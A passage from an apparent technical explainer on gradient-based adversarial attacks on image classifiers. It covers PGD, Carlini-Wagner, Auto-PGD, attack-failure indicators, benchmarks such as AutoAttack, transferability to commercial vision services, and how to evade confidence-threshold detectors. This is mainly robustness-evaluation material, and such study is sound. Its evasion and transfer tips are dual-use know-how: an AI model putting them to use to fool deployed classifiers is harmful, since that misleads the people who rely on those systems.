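Other attacks combine the two approaches. *Constrained Gradient Descent* (2021) argues that projecting an image back into the ball can undo progress towards misclassification. Its attack lets the image leave the ball during the search but adds a penalty to the loss when it does. This penalty applies only when the perturbation exceeds the budget, whereas the Carlini-Wagner penalty grows with any distance from the clean image.

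### What the two plots can show

Melis and colleagues plot each attack's progress in two graphs. The left one shows the attack losses falling over the iterations. The right one shows confidence in race car (dashed line) falling and confidence in tiger (solid line) rising for all three attacks. Melis and colleagues recommend such plots for choosing step sizes and checking that an attack has converged.

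The left graph rescales each loss separately, so that its highest value becomes 1 and its lowest becomes 0. This puts all three curves on one axis, but it hides whether and when each attack succeeded. A margin loss that falls from 15 to −3 crosses zero at 0.17 on the rescaled axis, and one that falls from 15 to −30 crosses it at 0.67. One that falls only from 15 to 14 also runs from 1 to 0, although that attack has failed. The change of label is visible only in the right-hand graph.

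The curves also do not seem to show the same quantity. Demontis and Pintor store c during the Carlini-Wagner attack to compute the objective, so that curve presumably includes the distance penalty. The PGD curves show only the margin loss. If the margin loss falls roughly in a straight line, the penalty at the Carlini-Wagner solution cancels half the fall in the weighted margin loss. The Carlini-Wagner curve then flattens gradually as the image approaches the solution, whereas PGD's loss falls at a steady rate until the image reaches the edge of the ball.

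The PGD curves also leave out everything after the best image, because Biggio and Demontis's solver deletes the rest of the path and its confidences. If the loss reached its minimum at iteration 30 and then rose, the curve would end at iteration 30. The solver also ignores the last image it evaluates when it picks the best one, so a full run of 50 iterations gives a curve of at most 49 points. The Carlini-Wagner path isn't cut this way and would show a late rise.

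The three curves are a poor basis for comparing the algorithms' speed, since Melis and colleagues chose the step sizes to make each attack converge in time. With a smaller step size, an attack would need more iterations. The attacks also differ in how much computation each iteration takes. secml's PGD computes one gradient for the target's logit and another for the leading rival's, while the Carlini-Wagner attack computes a single gradient for the combined loss.

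A fair comparison would need many photographs and target classes, the same care in tuning each attack, and the unscaled margin loss for all three attacks. It would also have to treat PGD-patch separately, because only the other two share an L2 budget.

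## How the loss falls, and how to tell when an attack has failed

In most attacks, the loss falls steeply at first and then levels off. This may mean the attack has found the best image its limits allow. The loss can also level off because the search is stuck or its gradients are useless, which makes the network look more robust than it is.

### The shape of each curve

The shapes described here follow from the update rules and from small examples, not from measurements on real networks.

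The Carlini-Wagner attack trades distance against misclassification. In the one-dimensional example with κ = 0 and c = 2, it minimises

r² + 2 · max(3 − 3r, 0)

On the clean image this sum is 6, all of it from the margin loss. As Adam moves the image away, the margin loss falls faster than the squared distance grows, and the sum reaches its minimum of 1 at the boundary, r = 1. The slope jumps there from −4 to +2, so the image keeps crossing back and forth. The two slopes cancel on average only if the image spends about twice as many iterations past the boundary as before it. Roughly a third of the images on the flat part of the curve would then still be labelled "race car", so the program saves the closest successful image instead of the last one.

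With c = 0.5, which is too small to change the label, the sum still falls from 1.5 to 0.94 and flattens as it would in a successful attack. Separate curves for margin loss and distance are needed to distinguish this failure from a success.

PGD's loss falls steadily until the image reaches the edge of the L2 ball, where only sideways movement still helps. Suppose the image is close to the best point on the edge. Let G be the length of the gradient at that point, and let h be the curvature of the loss in the sideways direction. One plain gradient step, followed by the projection, multiplies the remaining sideways error by about

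(1 − ηh) / (1 + ηG/ε)

The numerator comes from the gradient step, and the denominator comes from the projection, which shrinks the whole perturbation. With G = 1, h = 4 and ε = 1, the step size η has these effects:

| Step size η | Factor per iteration | Error left after 10 iterations | Path of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 60% | Creeps towards the best point |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.2% | Settles quickly |
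| 0.5 | −0.67 | 1.7% | Swings from side to side, then settles |
| 1 | −1.5 | More than at the start | Keeps bouncing |

With the smallest step, about 8% of the error would remain even after 50 iterations. The largest step overshoots by more each time, until the image is so far from the best point that the formula no longer applies. In a real network the curvature differs between directions, so a step that suits one direction may be too long for another. Sign steps can also oscillate, as in the earlier single-pixel example.

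PGD-patch had no effective L2 limit in the race car experiment, so its loss curve should instead bend because pixel values reach 0 or 1. If the slopes sᵢ stayed constant, a mid-grey value would reach its bound after 0.5 / (η|sᵢ|) iterations and lower the loss by 0.5|sᵢ|. Values with steep slopes contribute the most and reach their bounds first, so the loss falls fastest at the start. By the earlier gradient estimate, a typical value on the licence plate moves by about 0.02 per iteration and needs about half of the 50 iterations to get from mid-grey to a bound. Slopes are unlikely to stay constant over such large changes. Some values will overshoot and turn back, which probably makes the curve more ragged than whole-image PGD's.

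### What repeated runs have shown

Mądry and colleagues measured these curves for PGD with sign steps. Their attack raises the correct class's loss, so the curves go up instead of down. They ran PGD 20 times on the same image, each time from a random point in the L∞ ball. The loss rose similarly in every run and levelled off after a few iterations. The final values were close together, especially on CIFAR-10.

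They then repeated the attack from 10⁵ random starting points for each of five images and ran each one until the loss stopped rising. The final losses were again tightly clustered, with no outliers, but the end points were about as far apart as two random points in the ball would be, and their perturbations were nearly at right angles to each other. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above that of a random point. PGD therefore seems to find many separate solutions of about the same quality.

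This is good evidence that the starting point has little effect on the final loss. It is weaker evidence that the final loss is the highest possible, because all the runs use the same fixed-step method and could share its limits. Croce and Hein later attacked the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from Mądry's group with Auto-PGD and reached higher losses than PGD did with any of seven fixed step sizes. But their full set of attacks lowered accuracy under attack only modestly, from the published 47.0% to 44.0% for the CIFAR-10 network and from 89.6% to 88.5% for the MNIST network.

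Deng, He and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries*, prove that PGD converges for one kind of network. Their attacker maximises the squared error (y − f(x + δ))² within an L2 ball, where the network is

f(x) = Σᵣ aᵣ log(1 + exp(wᵣ · x))

The sum runs over the m hidden units. The theorem needs several assumptions:

- the weights are random and untrained, with each wᵣ drawn from a Gaussian distribution and each aᵣ equal to plus or minus 1/√m;
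- the number of hidden units m is at least of the order of d^(5/2), where d is the number of inputs;
- the budget ε is at most of the order of 1/(log m)², and the step size η is smaller than both ε² and a similar limit;
- the error y − f stays away from zero throughout the ball;
- the attack starts at a random point inside the ball.

With high probability, PGD then reaches a point on the edge of the ball, within about √η of a local optimum, in about 1/η² iterations or fewer. The proof shows that the gradient never vanishes inside the ball, so every step there makes progress, and that the edge has no saddle points to trap the search. If the step size also shrinks at a suitable rate, the image converges to the local optimum itself.

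The theorem matches the observed curve, with steady progress up to the edge and little change afterwards, but its assumptions are far from practice. ResNet-18 has 150,528 inputs, so d^(5/2) is about 9 × 10¹², and the network would need trillions of hidden units unless the unstated constant is tiny. The theorem also does not cover trained weights, deeper networks, pixel bounds or the losses attackers normally use. Deng and colleagues present it as an account of the first phase of adversarial training, when the weights are still random.

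### Auto-PGD: halving the step when progress slows

With a fixed step size, PGD must use the same step to explore the ball and to settle on a solution. Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε, long enough to cross the L∞ ball, and shortens it based on the attack's progress. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

The program checks its progress at set points, which become more frequent towards the end. In a run of 100 iterations, they come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

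- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check improved the loss;
- the last check left the step size unchanged, and the best loss has not improved since.

After halving the step, the program resumes from the best image so far. An image that bounces between two points improves its loss in only half of its steps, which triggers the 75% rule. If the program halved the step at every check, the step would be ε/64 by iteration 93. Each update also carries over a quarter of the previous movement, which steadies the early steps.

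In tests of 1,000 iterations, PGD with a fixed step size and the same momentum as Auto-PGD tended to plateau early, at a lower cross-entropy loss than Auto-PGD reached. Extremely small steps delayed the plateau but did not improve the results. A longer Auto-PGD run raises the loss more slowly at first, because it explores for longer, but ends at a higher loss. Croce and Hein conclude that the number of iterations is a poor indicator of a PGD attack's strength.

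They also compared three losses on 43 defended networks. The table gives the average robust accuracy, the share of images a network still labels correctly under attack. A lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Loss | Best fixed-step PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin loss | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| Difference of logits ratio (DLR) | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The step rule lowers the average by one or two percentage points, while dropping cross-entropy lowers it by four or five, so the loss again matters more than the step rule.

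### Losses that do not depend on the logits' scale

Croce and Hein designed the DLR loss so that multiplying all the logits by a constant has no effect on it. This avoids the vanishing gradients that a saturated softmax causes. With s for the source class, t for the target class and Z₍₁₎, Z₍₂₎ and so on for the logits from highest to lowest, the targeted version is

DLR loss = (Z(x)ₛ − Z(x)ₜ) / (Z₍₁₎ − ½(Z₍₃₎ + Z₍₄₎))

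Suppose a network gives race car a logit of 4, sports car 2, tiger 1 and truck 0. With tiger as the target, the DLR loss is 3 / 3.5, or 0.86. If every logit were 100 times as large, the margin loss would rise from 3 to 300, but the DLR loss would still be 0.86. The numerator compares the target only with the source class, so a negative value means that tiger has overtaken race car, but sports car could still be ahead of both.

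Very small logits can also weaken an attack. In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) ran Auto-PGD with several losses on 19 CIFAR-10 networks. On one network with logits close to zero, robust accuracy was 52.3% with cross-entropy, 47.8% with the margin loss and 21.3% with DLR. Rescaling the logits lowered the cross-entropy figure to 18.3%. Schwinn and colleagues explain that the loss barely changes between iterations when all the confidences are similar. The direction of the gradient may also matter, because with nearly equal confidences cross-entropy pushes up all the wrong classes about equally instead of concentrating on the closest one.

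Their own loss, Jitter, rescales the logits to a fixed range, measures the Euclidean distance between the softmax output and the correct answer, and adds random noise to the output so that the attack tries more classes. Jitter gave the lowest accuracy on all 19 networks, including 7.5% on the one with tiny logits. Of the three older losses, cross-entropy was the strongest on four networks.

### Constrained Gradient Descent: a penalty instead of a projection

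Even a well-scaled margin loss can leave an attack cycling between classes indefinitely, because it pushes down only the leading rival and another class may then take the lead. *Constrained Gradient Descent* describes an attack in which two wrong classes kept alternating as the top prediction while the target class stayed below both. The paper measures how common this is by running Auto-PGD with the margin loss on 512 CIFAR-10 images. For 226 of them on one defended network, and 265 on another, the prediction switched to the same class at least ten times at one or more of the tested budgets.

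Their replacement adds up the lead of every class that is ahead of the target:

loss = Σᵢ max(0, Z(x)ᵢ − Z(x)ₜ)

The published version adds a tiny constant to handle ties. In the three-class example with logits 4, 2 and 1, the sum is 3 + 1 = 4. A downhill step now lowers the logits for both race car and sports car, and a class drops out of the sum once the target's logit is higher than its own.

The attack also replaces the projection. For each colour value, the program computes the overrun, which is the distance by which the value lies outside both its pixel bounds and the L∞ budget, or zero if it is inside. It then minimises

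w · (misclassification loss) + (1 − w) · (sum of squared overruns)

The weight w starts at 0.1. At first the image may exceed the budget, up to a threshold between 1.5 and 8 times ε. The program halves w whenever the image passes this threshold, and every 15 iterations it moves the threshold closer to ε. It updates the image with Adam, which uses the size of each slope as well as its sign. After each iteration the program rounds and clips a copy of the image to make a valid 8-bit picture, and it stops if the network assigns that copy to the target class.

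On ImageNet, this attack succeeded 11.0% more often than Auto-PGD with the margin loss at a budget of 4/255, and 13.6% more often at 8/255. Each run also took 11 to 19% less time. Most of the gain seems to come from the new loss, since Auto-PGD with that loss was on average only 0.3 to 1.3% behind. The comparison slightly favours the new attack, because its starting threshold was tuned for each defence, while Auto-PGD has nothing to tune. Each attack missed some adversarial images that others found, which is a reason to run several.

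### Six failures and their warning signs

A better optimiser does not help if the gradients are meaningless or the program discards its best image. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) lists six ways gradient-based attacks fail, with an automatic test for each.

| Failure | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Replace the derivative of the faulty component with that of the identity function |
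| Random or noisy gradients | The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, among 100 points within an L2 distance of 0.001 | Average the loss over many random variations |
| Faulty program | The last image fails, although an earlier one succeeded | Return the best image |
| Unfinished search | The best loss is still falling noticeably in the last ten iterations | Use more iterations or a longer step |
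| Attack on the wrong model | The image fools a stand-in model but not the defended one | Include the whole defence in the loss |
| Bad local minimum | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

Earlier researchers had described four of these failures, but the faulty program and the bad local minimum are new. The program error affected the PGD code in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, four popular libraries.

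For the unfinished search, "noticeably" means at least 1% of the total fall. If the best loss went from 15 to −3 over the whole run, a drop of 0.18 or more in the last ten iterations triggers the warning. The test with an unlimited budget works because the space of all valid images contains images of other classes, so if the attack can't reach any of them, the attack is at fault.

Pintor and colleagues recommend checking the gradients on a few images before running the full attack, because the later steps are pointless if the gradients are bad. The user then runs the attack and looks for the next three warning signs. If the attack still fails for no visible reason, the user runs the unlimited-budget test.

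They applied the procedure to seven published defences whose original tests had problems, using 100 images for each. The figures are robust accuracies. "Repaired attack" means the original attack with the remedies applied.

| Defence | Original test | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all (a network with a very noisy loss) | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
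| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a weakness into a strength (a detector) | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection (a detector) | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The ensemble's 48% robust accuracy came from an attack with only ten iterations, and raising this to 100 reduced it to zero. JPEG compression has no usable derivative, so the original test created images by attacking the network without the compression, and most of them failed against the full system. When Pintor and colleagues approximated the derivative and attacked the whole system, robust accuracy fell to 1%. They averaged the gradient over 2,000 random points for k-winners-take-all, but some warning signs remained, so the true robust accuracy may be below 9%.

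Two ordinary networks, one with no defence and one with adversarial training, served as a check. Their robust accuracies under PGD were 0% and 48% respectively, and none of the warnings appeared.

Auto-PGD would have exposed some of these defences without any diagnosis, but which loss worked depended on the defence. DLR defeated distillation, where cross-entropy failed completely, while the first detector showed nearly the reverse. Neither loss defeated JPEG compression.

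Pintor and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD on six stronger defences from recent papers. Even with an unlimited budget, it failed on two to ten of the ten images they tried per network. They call the published evaluations of these networks unreliable. This is a fair warning about the attack, but they did not repair the attacks, so it is unclear how far the published accuracies would fall with repaired ones.

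An attack may still have failed even if it triggers none of the six indicators, as Pintor and colleagues acknowledge. The test for an unfinished search tracks only the best loss so far, so it can detect a step that is too short but not one that makes the image bounce back and forth. The indicators also miss a patch attack that stalls because the ball projection wastes part of the L2 budget, as in the earlier example. Such an attack passes all six tests because its loss flattens and it would succeed with an unlimited budget.

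### AttackBench: the program matters as much as the algorithm

In AttackBench, Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine networks, five for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. A wrapper around each network counts the forward and backward passes and saves the best image the attack finds, so an attack isn't scored lower for returning a worse one.

Their optimality score starts from a curve of robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. A stronger attack makes the curve drop sooner and leaves a smaller area A under it. For comparison, they build an ideal attack by taking, for every image, the smallest successful perturbation that any implementation found. The score on one network is

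optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

where ρ is the accuracy on clean images, A* is the area for the ideal attack, and ε₀ is the budget at which the ideal attack brings accuracy to zero. Suppose there are two images, both correctly classified at the start, and the smallest known perturbations have sizes 1 and 3. The ideal area is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. An attack that finds sizes 2 and 3 has an area of 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so its optimality is (3 − 2.5) / (3 − 2), or 50%. An attack's overall score is its average over the networks for each data set.

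For PGD, the benchmark tries ten budgets per image. It doubles or halves the budget until it has bracketed the smallest one that works, then narrows the gap. The next table shows the L2 scores on the CIFAR-10 networks. It gives the range across libraries for Carlini-Wagner and PGD, but only the best result for Auto-PGD, counting a version that tries several target classes.

| CIFAR-10 network | Carlini-Wagner | PGD | Best Auto-PGD |
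|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 65.3–96.0% | 51.4–96.1% | 98.9% |
| Certified defence | 44.0–60.3% | 19.5–68.9% | 81.1% |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 44.8–95.2% | 45.2–87.3% | 96.6% |
| k-winners-take-all | 58.0–79.0% | 66.6–80.3% | 95.8% |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 68.8–95.5% | 29.4–94.9% | 97.5% |

Under L2, the best Carlini-Wagner implementation and the best PGD implementation are within nine points of each other on every network, and neither is always ahead. Two implementations of the same attack can differ by as much as 65 points, so choosing a good implementation matters more than choosing between the attacks. Under L∞, the best PGD implementation beats the best Carlini-Wagner implementation on all five networks, by 3 to 36 points.

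The best-known discrepancy is for Auto-PGD under L1 on CIFAR-10, where optimality is 90.9% with the original code but 26% with the ART library. ART starts each attack from five random points by default, while the original code starts from one. The extra starts use up the limit of 2,000 passes before the program has tried smaller budgets. The gap is therefore partly a result of the benchmark's rules, since restarting would do no harm if computing time were unlimited. The original code also uses a version of Auto-PGD designed for L1, which may explain some of the gap.

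Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) summarise the same experiments in *Evaluating the Evaluators* for people choosing an attack. They attribute the 90.9% to another library, AdvLib, but the scores for the individual networks average about 91% for the original code and 81% for AdvLib. They highlight four attacks: σ-zero for L0, DDN for L2, PDPGD for several norms, and Auto-PGD. None reached 100% in the benchmark, so a combination of attacks still finds smaller perturbations than any single one. They mainly advise checking an attack's code, including its default settings, before relying on it to judge a network.

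### The standard test in 2026

AutoAttack is still the usual standard in 2026 for comparing defences against perturbations of limited size. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for any new defence. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, untargeted;
- Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, aimed in turn at nine target classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation, also for nine target classes;
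- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients and makes 5,000 queries.

The first three run for 100 iterations each time. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. In the original tests on 49 networks, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the defence's own paper reported in all but one case, and in 13 cases the difference was more than ten percentage points. Using several attacks matters because each can miss adversarial examples that another finds. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 points worse than the best attack on the same network, whereas the DLR version was never more than 12 points worse.

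The public leaderboard RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every submitted network. It also flags a result as doubtful if Square Attack does better than the three gradient-based attacks, since this suggests the gradients are misleading. Common L∞ budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

The amount of computation AutoAttack needs is one reason to look for alternatives. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* reports a higher success rate than AutoAttack on most of the robust networks it covers, with about 1/38 of the forward passes and 1/16 of the backward passes. A standard test is not enough for a defence that includes a detector, a random component or a step without a derivative. The evaluator has to build an attack on the whole system and check it for the six failures. Patches also need their own tests, because AutoAttack limits the size of a perturbation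 but not its location.

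## Confidence in the source and target classes during an attack

Because of the softmax function, the target class's confidence can stay near zero for half of an attack and then rise to nearly 1 within a few iterations, even if the loss falls at a constant rate.

### From a steady loss to a sudden jump

If only two classes have any real chance of winning, such as race car (s) and tiger (t), the softmax formula simplifies to

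confidence in t = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = Z(x)ₜ − Z(x)ₛ

This is the logistic function, which has an S-shaped graph. The margin loss is −d.

| d | Margin loss | Confidence in tiger | Confidence in race car | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 6.00 |
| −4 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 4.02 |
| −2 | 2 | 0.119 | 0.881 | 2.13 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.731 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.69 |
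| 1 | −1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.31 |
| 2 | −2 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.13 |
| 4 | −4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.02 |
| 6 | −6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.00 |

The slope of the curve is 0.25 in the middle and only about 0.0025 at either end of the table.

If an attack lowers the margin loss from 15 to −10 in 50 equal steps, the loss is more than halfway down after 26 iterations, but confidence in tiger is only 12%. Eight iterations later, that confidence is 88%. A sudden crossing in a plot like the one Melis and colleagues drew for the race car therefore doesn't mean that the attack sped up.

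Other classes move this curve to the right. In the extreme case, all 999 non-target classes have the same logit, and the target's logit must exceed theirs by ln 999, or about 6.9, for its confidence to reach 0.5.

### How straight the logit's path is

Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's logit rises almost linearly along the straight line from the clean image to the adversarial one. They tested this on the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the correlation between the logit and the position on the line was above 0.9.

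The logistic function therefore approximates the general shape of the confidence curve well, but a relationship with a correlation above 0.9 can still be noticeably curved. For example, y = x² has a correlation of 0.97 with x between 0 and 1. The confidence also depends on the other classes' logits, which would have to change steadily too for the logistic shape to hold. An attack rarely moves in a straight line with equal steps, so confidence plotted against iterations can look more uneven than confidence plotted against distance.

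The shape of the confidence curve also depends on where the attack stops. With κ = 0, the adversarial image is at the decision boundary, where d is about 0, so the curve covers only the lower half of the S and is steepest at the end. The flat top appears only if the attack continues well past the boundary.

### When the source loses and when the target wins

During a targeted attack, the source class stops having the highest confidence, the target class starts to have it, and the target's confidence may then approach 1. The first two events coincide unless a third class has the highest confidence in between. The next table shows how they can happen at different times in the three-class example, with each class's confidence in brackets after its logit.

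| Image | Race car | Sports car | Tiger | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 (0.844) | 2 (0.114) | 1 (0.042) | 3 |
| Source has lost first place | 3 (0.331) | 3.5 (0.547) | 2 (0.122) | 1.5 |
| Target has gained first place | 2 (0.122) | 3 (0.331) | 3.5 (0.547) | −0.5 |
| Target's confidence is near 1 | 0 (0.000) | 1 (0.001) | 8 (0.999) | −7 |

An untargeted attack would already have succeeded in the second row.

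Suppose the attack instead ends with logits of 1 for race car, 6 for sports car and 3 for tiger. Confidence in race car has fallen from 84.4% to 0.6%, but almost all of it has moved to sports car, which is now at 94.6%. Tiger has only risen from 4.2% to 4.7%, and the margin loss is still 3. The targeted attack has failed, although it would look successful in a plot of the source class's confidence alone.

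Targeted attacks can also fail by a small margin. *Constrained Gradient Descent* describes a case in which two other classes alternated as the top prediction. In the last 40 of 100 iterations, which the paper plots, the confidences of the target and these two classes all stayed roughly between 0.25 and 0.43.

The target's maximum confidence also depends on the network. Schwinn and colleagues found an average confidence of 0.948 on two of their 19 CIFAR-10 networks and 0.666 on most of the others. On two networks with very small logits, no prediction had a confidence above 0.51. An attack on such a network could succeed without the target's confidence coming near 1.

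### Where each attack stops

The attacks' stopping rules lead to very different final confidences. In the following table, the last column assumes that only one rival matters.

| Stopping rule | Target's lead in logits | Target's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner with κ = 0 | About 0 | About 0.5 |
| Stop at 90% confidence, as in Karmon and colleagues' patch attack | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| Carlini-Wagner with κ = 5 | About 5 | 0.993 |
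| Carlini-Wagner with κ = 20 | About 20 | 0.999999998 |
| PGD, which runs until the loss is flat or the iterations run out | Whatever the budget allows | Anywhere between 0 and 1 |

With κ = 0, the target class's confidence is only just above that of the next most likely class, and it can be well below 0.5 if several other classes have similar confidence. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner call images made this way "low-confidence" adversarial examples, and those made with a larger κ "high-confidence".

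The target's final lead under PGD depends on the loss function as well as the budget. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, averaged the logits of 50 images during targeted attacks on ResNet-50. With cross-entropy, the target's lead grew quickly in the first few iterations and levelled off at around 10, after which the logits of the target and its rivals fell together. When the attack maximised the target's logit instead, the lead kept growing. Confidence curves would hardly show this difference, because a lead of 10 already gives a confidence of 0.99995 against a single rival.

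### Does a larger lead help an image fool other networks?

Carlini and Wagner tested whether images made with a larger κ transfer better, meaning that they more often fool a network other than the one attacked. They trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training data. As κ rose from 0 to 20, the share of images that also fooled the second network rose linearly to nearly 100%. When the second network used defensive distillation, κ had to reach 40 for a similar result.

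Seventy percent of this gain came between κ = 6 and κ = 20, after the attacked network's confidence had almost stopped changing. With ten classes, a lead of 6 already guarantees a confidence of about 0.98. Confidence on the attacked network is therefore a poor guide to how well these images transfer.

A larger κ also produces a larger perturbation, which could explain part of the improvement in transfer. *TREND* (2020) found that Carlini-Wagner images transferred poorly with κ = 0 and better with κ = 30, but the perturbations were also larger in both L2 and L∞ norm.

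Weng and colleagues avoid much of this problem by giving every attack the same L∞ budget of 16/255. They made targeted images on ResNet-50 and tested them on DenseNet-121. The table gives the percentage that DenseNet-121 assigned to the target class.

| Loss | 20 iterations | 100 iterations | 300 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.0 | 40.2 | 42.7 |
| Target's logit only | 31.4 | 64.0 | 71.8 |
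| Cross-entropy with logits divided by 5 | 33.3 | 69.9 | 77.8 |

Dividing the logits by 5 means the largest logit must lead the others by about five times as much before the softmax saturates. The attack therefore keeps improving for longer, while an attack using ordinary cross-entropy gains little after 100 iterations.

Weng and colleagues attribute the plateau to vanishing gradients. This can't be the whole explanation, because their attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so a smaller gradient doesn't shorten the steps. Dividing the logits also makes more of the rival classes contribute to the gradient, which changes its direction, and this may be the more important effect.

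The substitute network affects the success rate at least as much as the loss does. With VGG-16 as the substitute, the same three losses achieved success rates of only 0.3%, 13.9% and 7.8% on DenseNet-121 after 300 iterations.

Results on commercial systems give weaker support for raising κ. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, sent adversarial images to image-recognition services from Amazon, Google, Alibaba and Baidu. They compared two measures of the wrong class's lead on the substitute network, the gap in logits and the gap in confidences. Success rose almost linearly with the gap in confidences, but only Baidu's service was clearly more vulnerable to images with a larger gap in logits. In a separate test of the Carlini-Wagner attack, raising κ from 60 to 200 on one substitute did not improve transfer to Amazon's service.

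These findings conflict less than they seem to. Mao and colleagues pooled images from many substitutes whose logits may have had different scales, so a lead of 10 could be large on one network and small on another. The lowest κ they tested was also far above 20, by which point transfer between the two MNIST networks had levelled off. A larger κ probably helps up to a point when the two networks are similar, but an attacker can't rely on this against an unknown system. Mao and colleagues also found a correlation of more than 0.8 between a perturbation's L2 size and how often the services misclassified the image, which supports the suspicion that size explains part of κ's effect.

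More recent attacks succeed more often by working on the network's internal features. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, made targeted images on ResNet-50 and tested them on 13 models, including ResNet-50 itself and five defences. Maximising the target's logit succeeded 14.8% of the time on average, and a method based on the logit margin 14.5%. An attack that randomly mixes in features from clean images reached 37.7%. Against four of the five defences, all three attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time.

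Wang and colleagues report 22.8% for the logit attack from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, while Weng and colleagues report 62.4% with the same budget and number of iterations. Weng and colleagues also resized the image randomly and smoothed the gradient, which may explain much of the gap.

### Why near-certainty doesn't mean a natural image

Softmax divides all the confidence among the classes the network was trained on, which usually don't include "none of these". A confidence near 1 means only that one logit is well above the others, so the image may not look like anything recognisable. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used evolutionary algorithms and gradient ascent to create images that people couldn't recognise but that networks labelled with 99.99% confidence, including white noise labelled "lion".

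Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, give a mathematical reason. Many networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into regions, and within each region the logits are linear:

Z(x) = Vx + a

Here V is a matrix and a is a list of constants, both fixed within the region. An input that moves away from the training data in a straight line eventually stays in one region, where the gaps between logits almost always grow in proportion to distance. If the gap between the largest logit and a single competing logit grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, it grows by 6 over 12 units, which is enough to raise the confidence from 0.5 to 0.998.

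Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, which limits how far an image can move from the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that moving an image away therefore can't make the confidence arbitrarily high. But adversarial images don't need to move far, since the attack changes them in a direction in which the logits change quickly. Hein and colleagues also propose a training method that lowers confidence far from the training data, with little effect on ordinary test accuracy.

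### Detecting attacks by low confidence

A defender might reject any image whose highest confidence is below a threshold, which works well against an attacker who stops at the decision boundary. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) found in *Adversarial Examples Detection beyond Image Space* that confidence helps to reveal very small perturbations, which most detectors miss. In *Learning to Detect Adversarial Examples Based on Class Scores* (2021), detectors using only the network's class scores reached 96% to 98% on images from the boundary attack, which also produces very small perturbations.

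An attacker who knows about the threshold can simply go further. In the one-dimensional example, the margin loss at distance r is 3 − 3r. With a single rival, the attacker needs these distances:

| Confidence threshold | Lead needed | Distance r |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.73 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.53 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 3.30 |

The defence forces the attacker to use a larger perturbation but doesn't prevent the attack. A threshold of 0.99 would also reject the clean photograph, whose lead of 3 gives it a confidence of 0.953. *AEGIS* (2026) notes that early detectors assumed attacks would lower confidence, and that adaptive attacks can keep it high.

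High confidence may make an attack easier to detect from the network's internal activity. *SafetyNet* (2017) reports that adversarial images with high confidence tend to cause more unusual activity inside the network, while those near the decision boundary cause more normal activity but have low confidence. A detector that uses both signals could therefore be harder to evade. But a detector may not work across the whole range of confidences. *ML-LOO* (2019) tested detectors on Carlini-Wagner images with low, high and mixed confidence, and three earlier detectors did poorly on the mixture.

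Confidence is more useful when training has prepared the network for attacks. According to *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021), it is a simple but good rejection signal for networks trained on PGD images. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) trains the network to have low confidence on perturbed images. *Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023) explains that this method's training label changes gradually from the correct class to an even split among all classes as the perturbation grows. With ten classes, the halfway label gives 0.55 to the correct class and 0.05 to each of the others.

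*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* sets the confidence threshold to keep 99% of correctly classified clean images, then tests the defence with a version of PGD that maximises confidence. This is a much fairer test than an attack that stops at the decision boundary. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* argues that the defence still has a weakness, because training adjusts the confidence in the correct class but the filter checks the highest confidence, which may be unreliable when the network has chosen the wrong class.

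## The shape of the perturbations: spread thin, flat or concentrated

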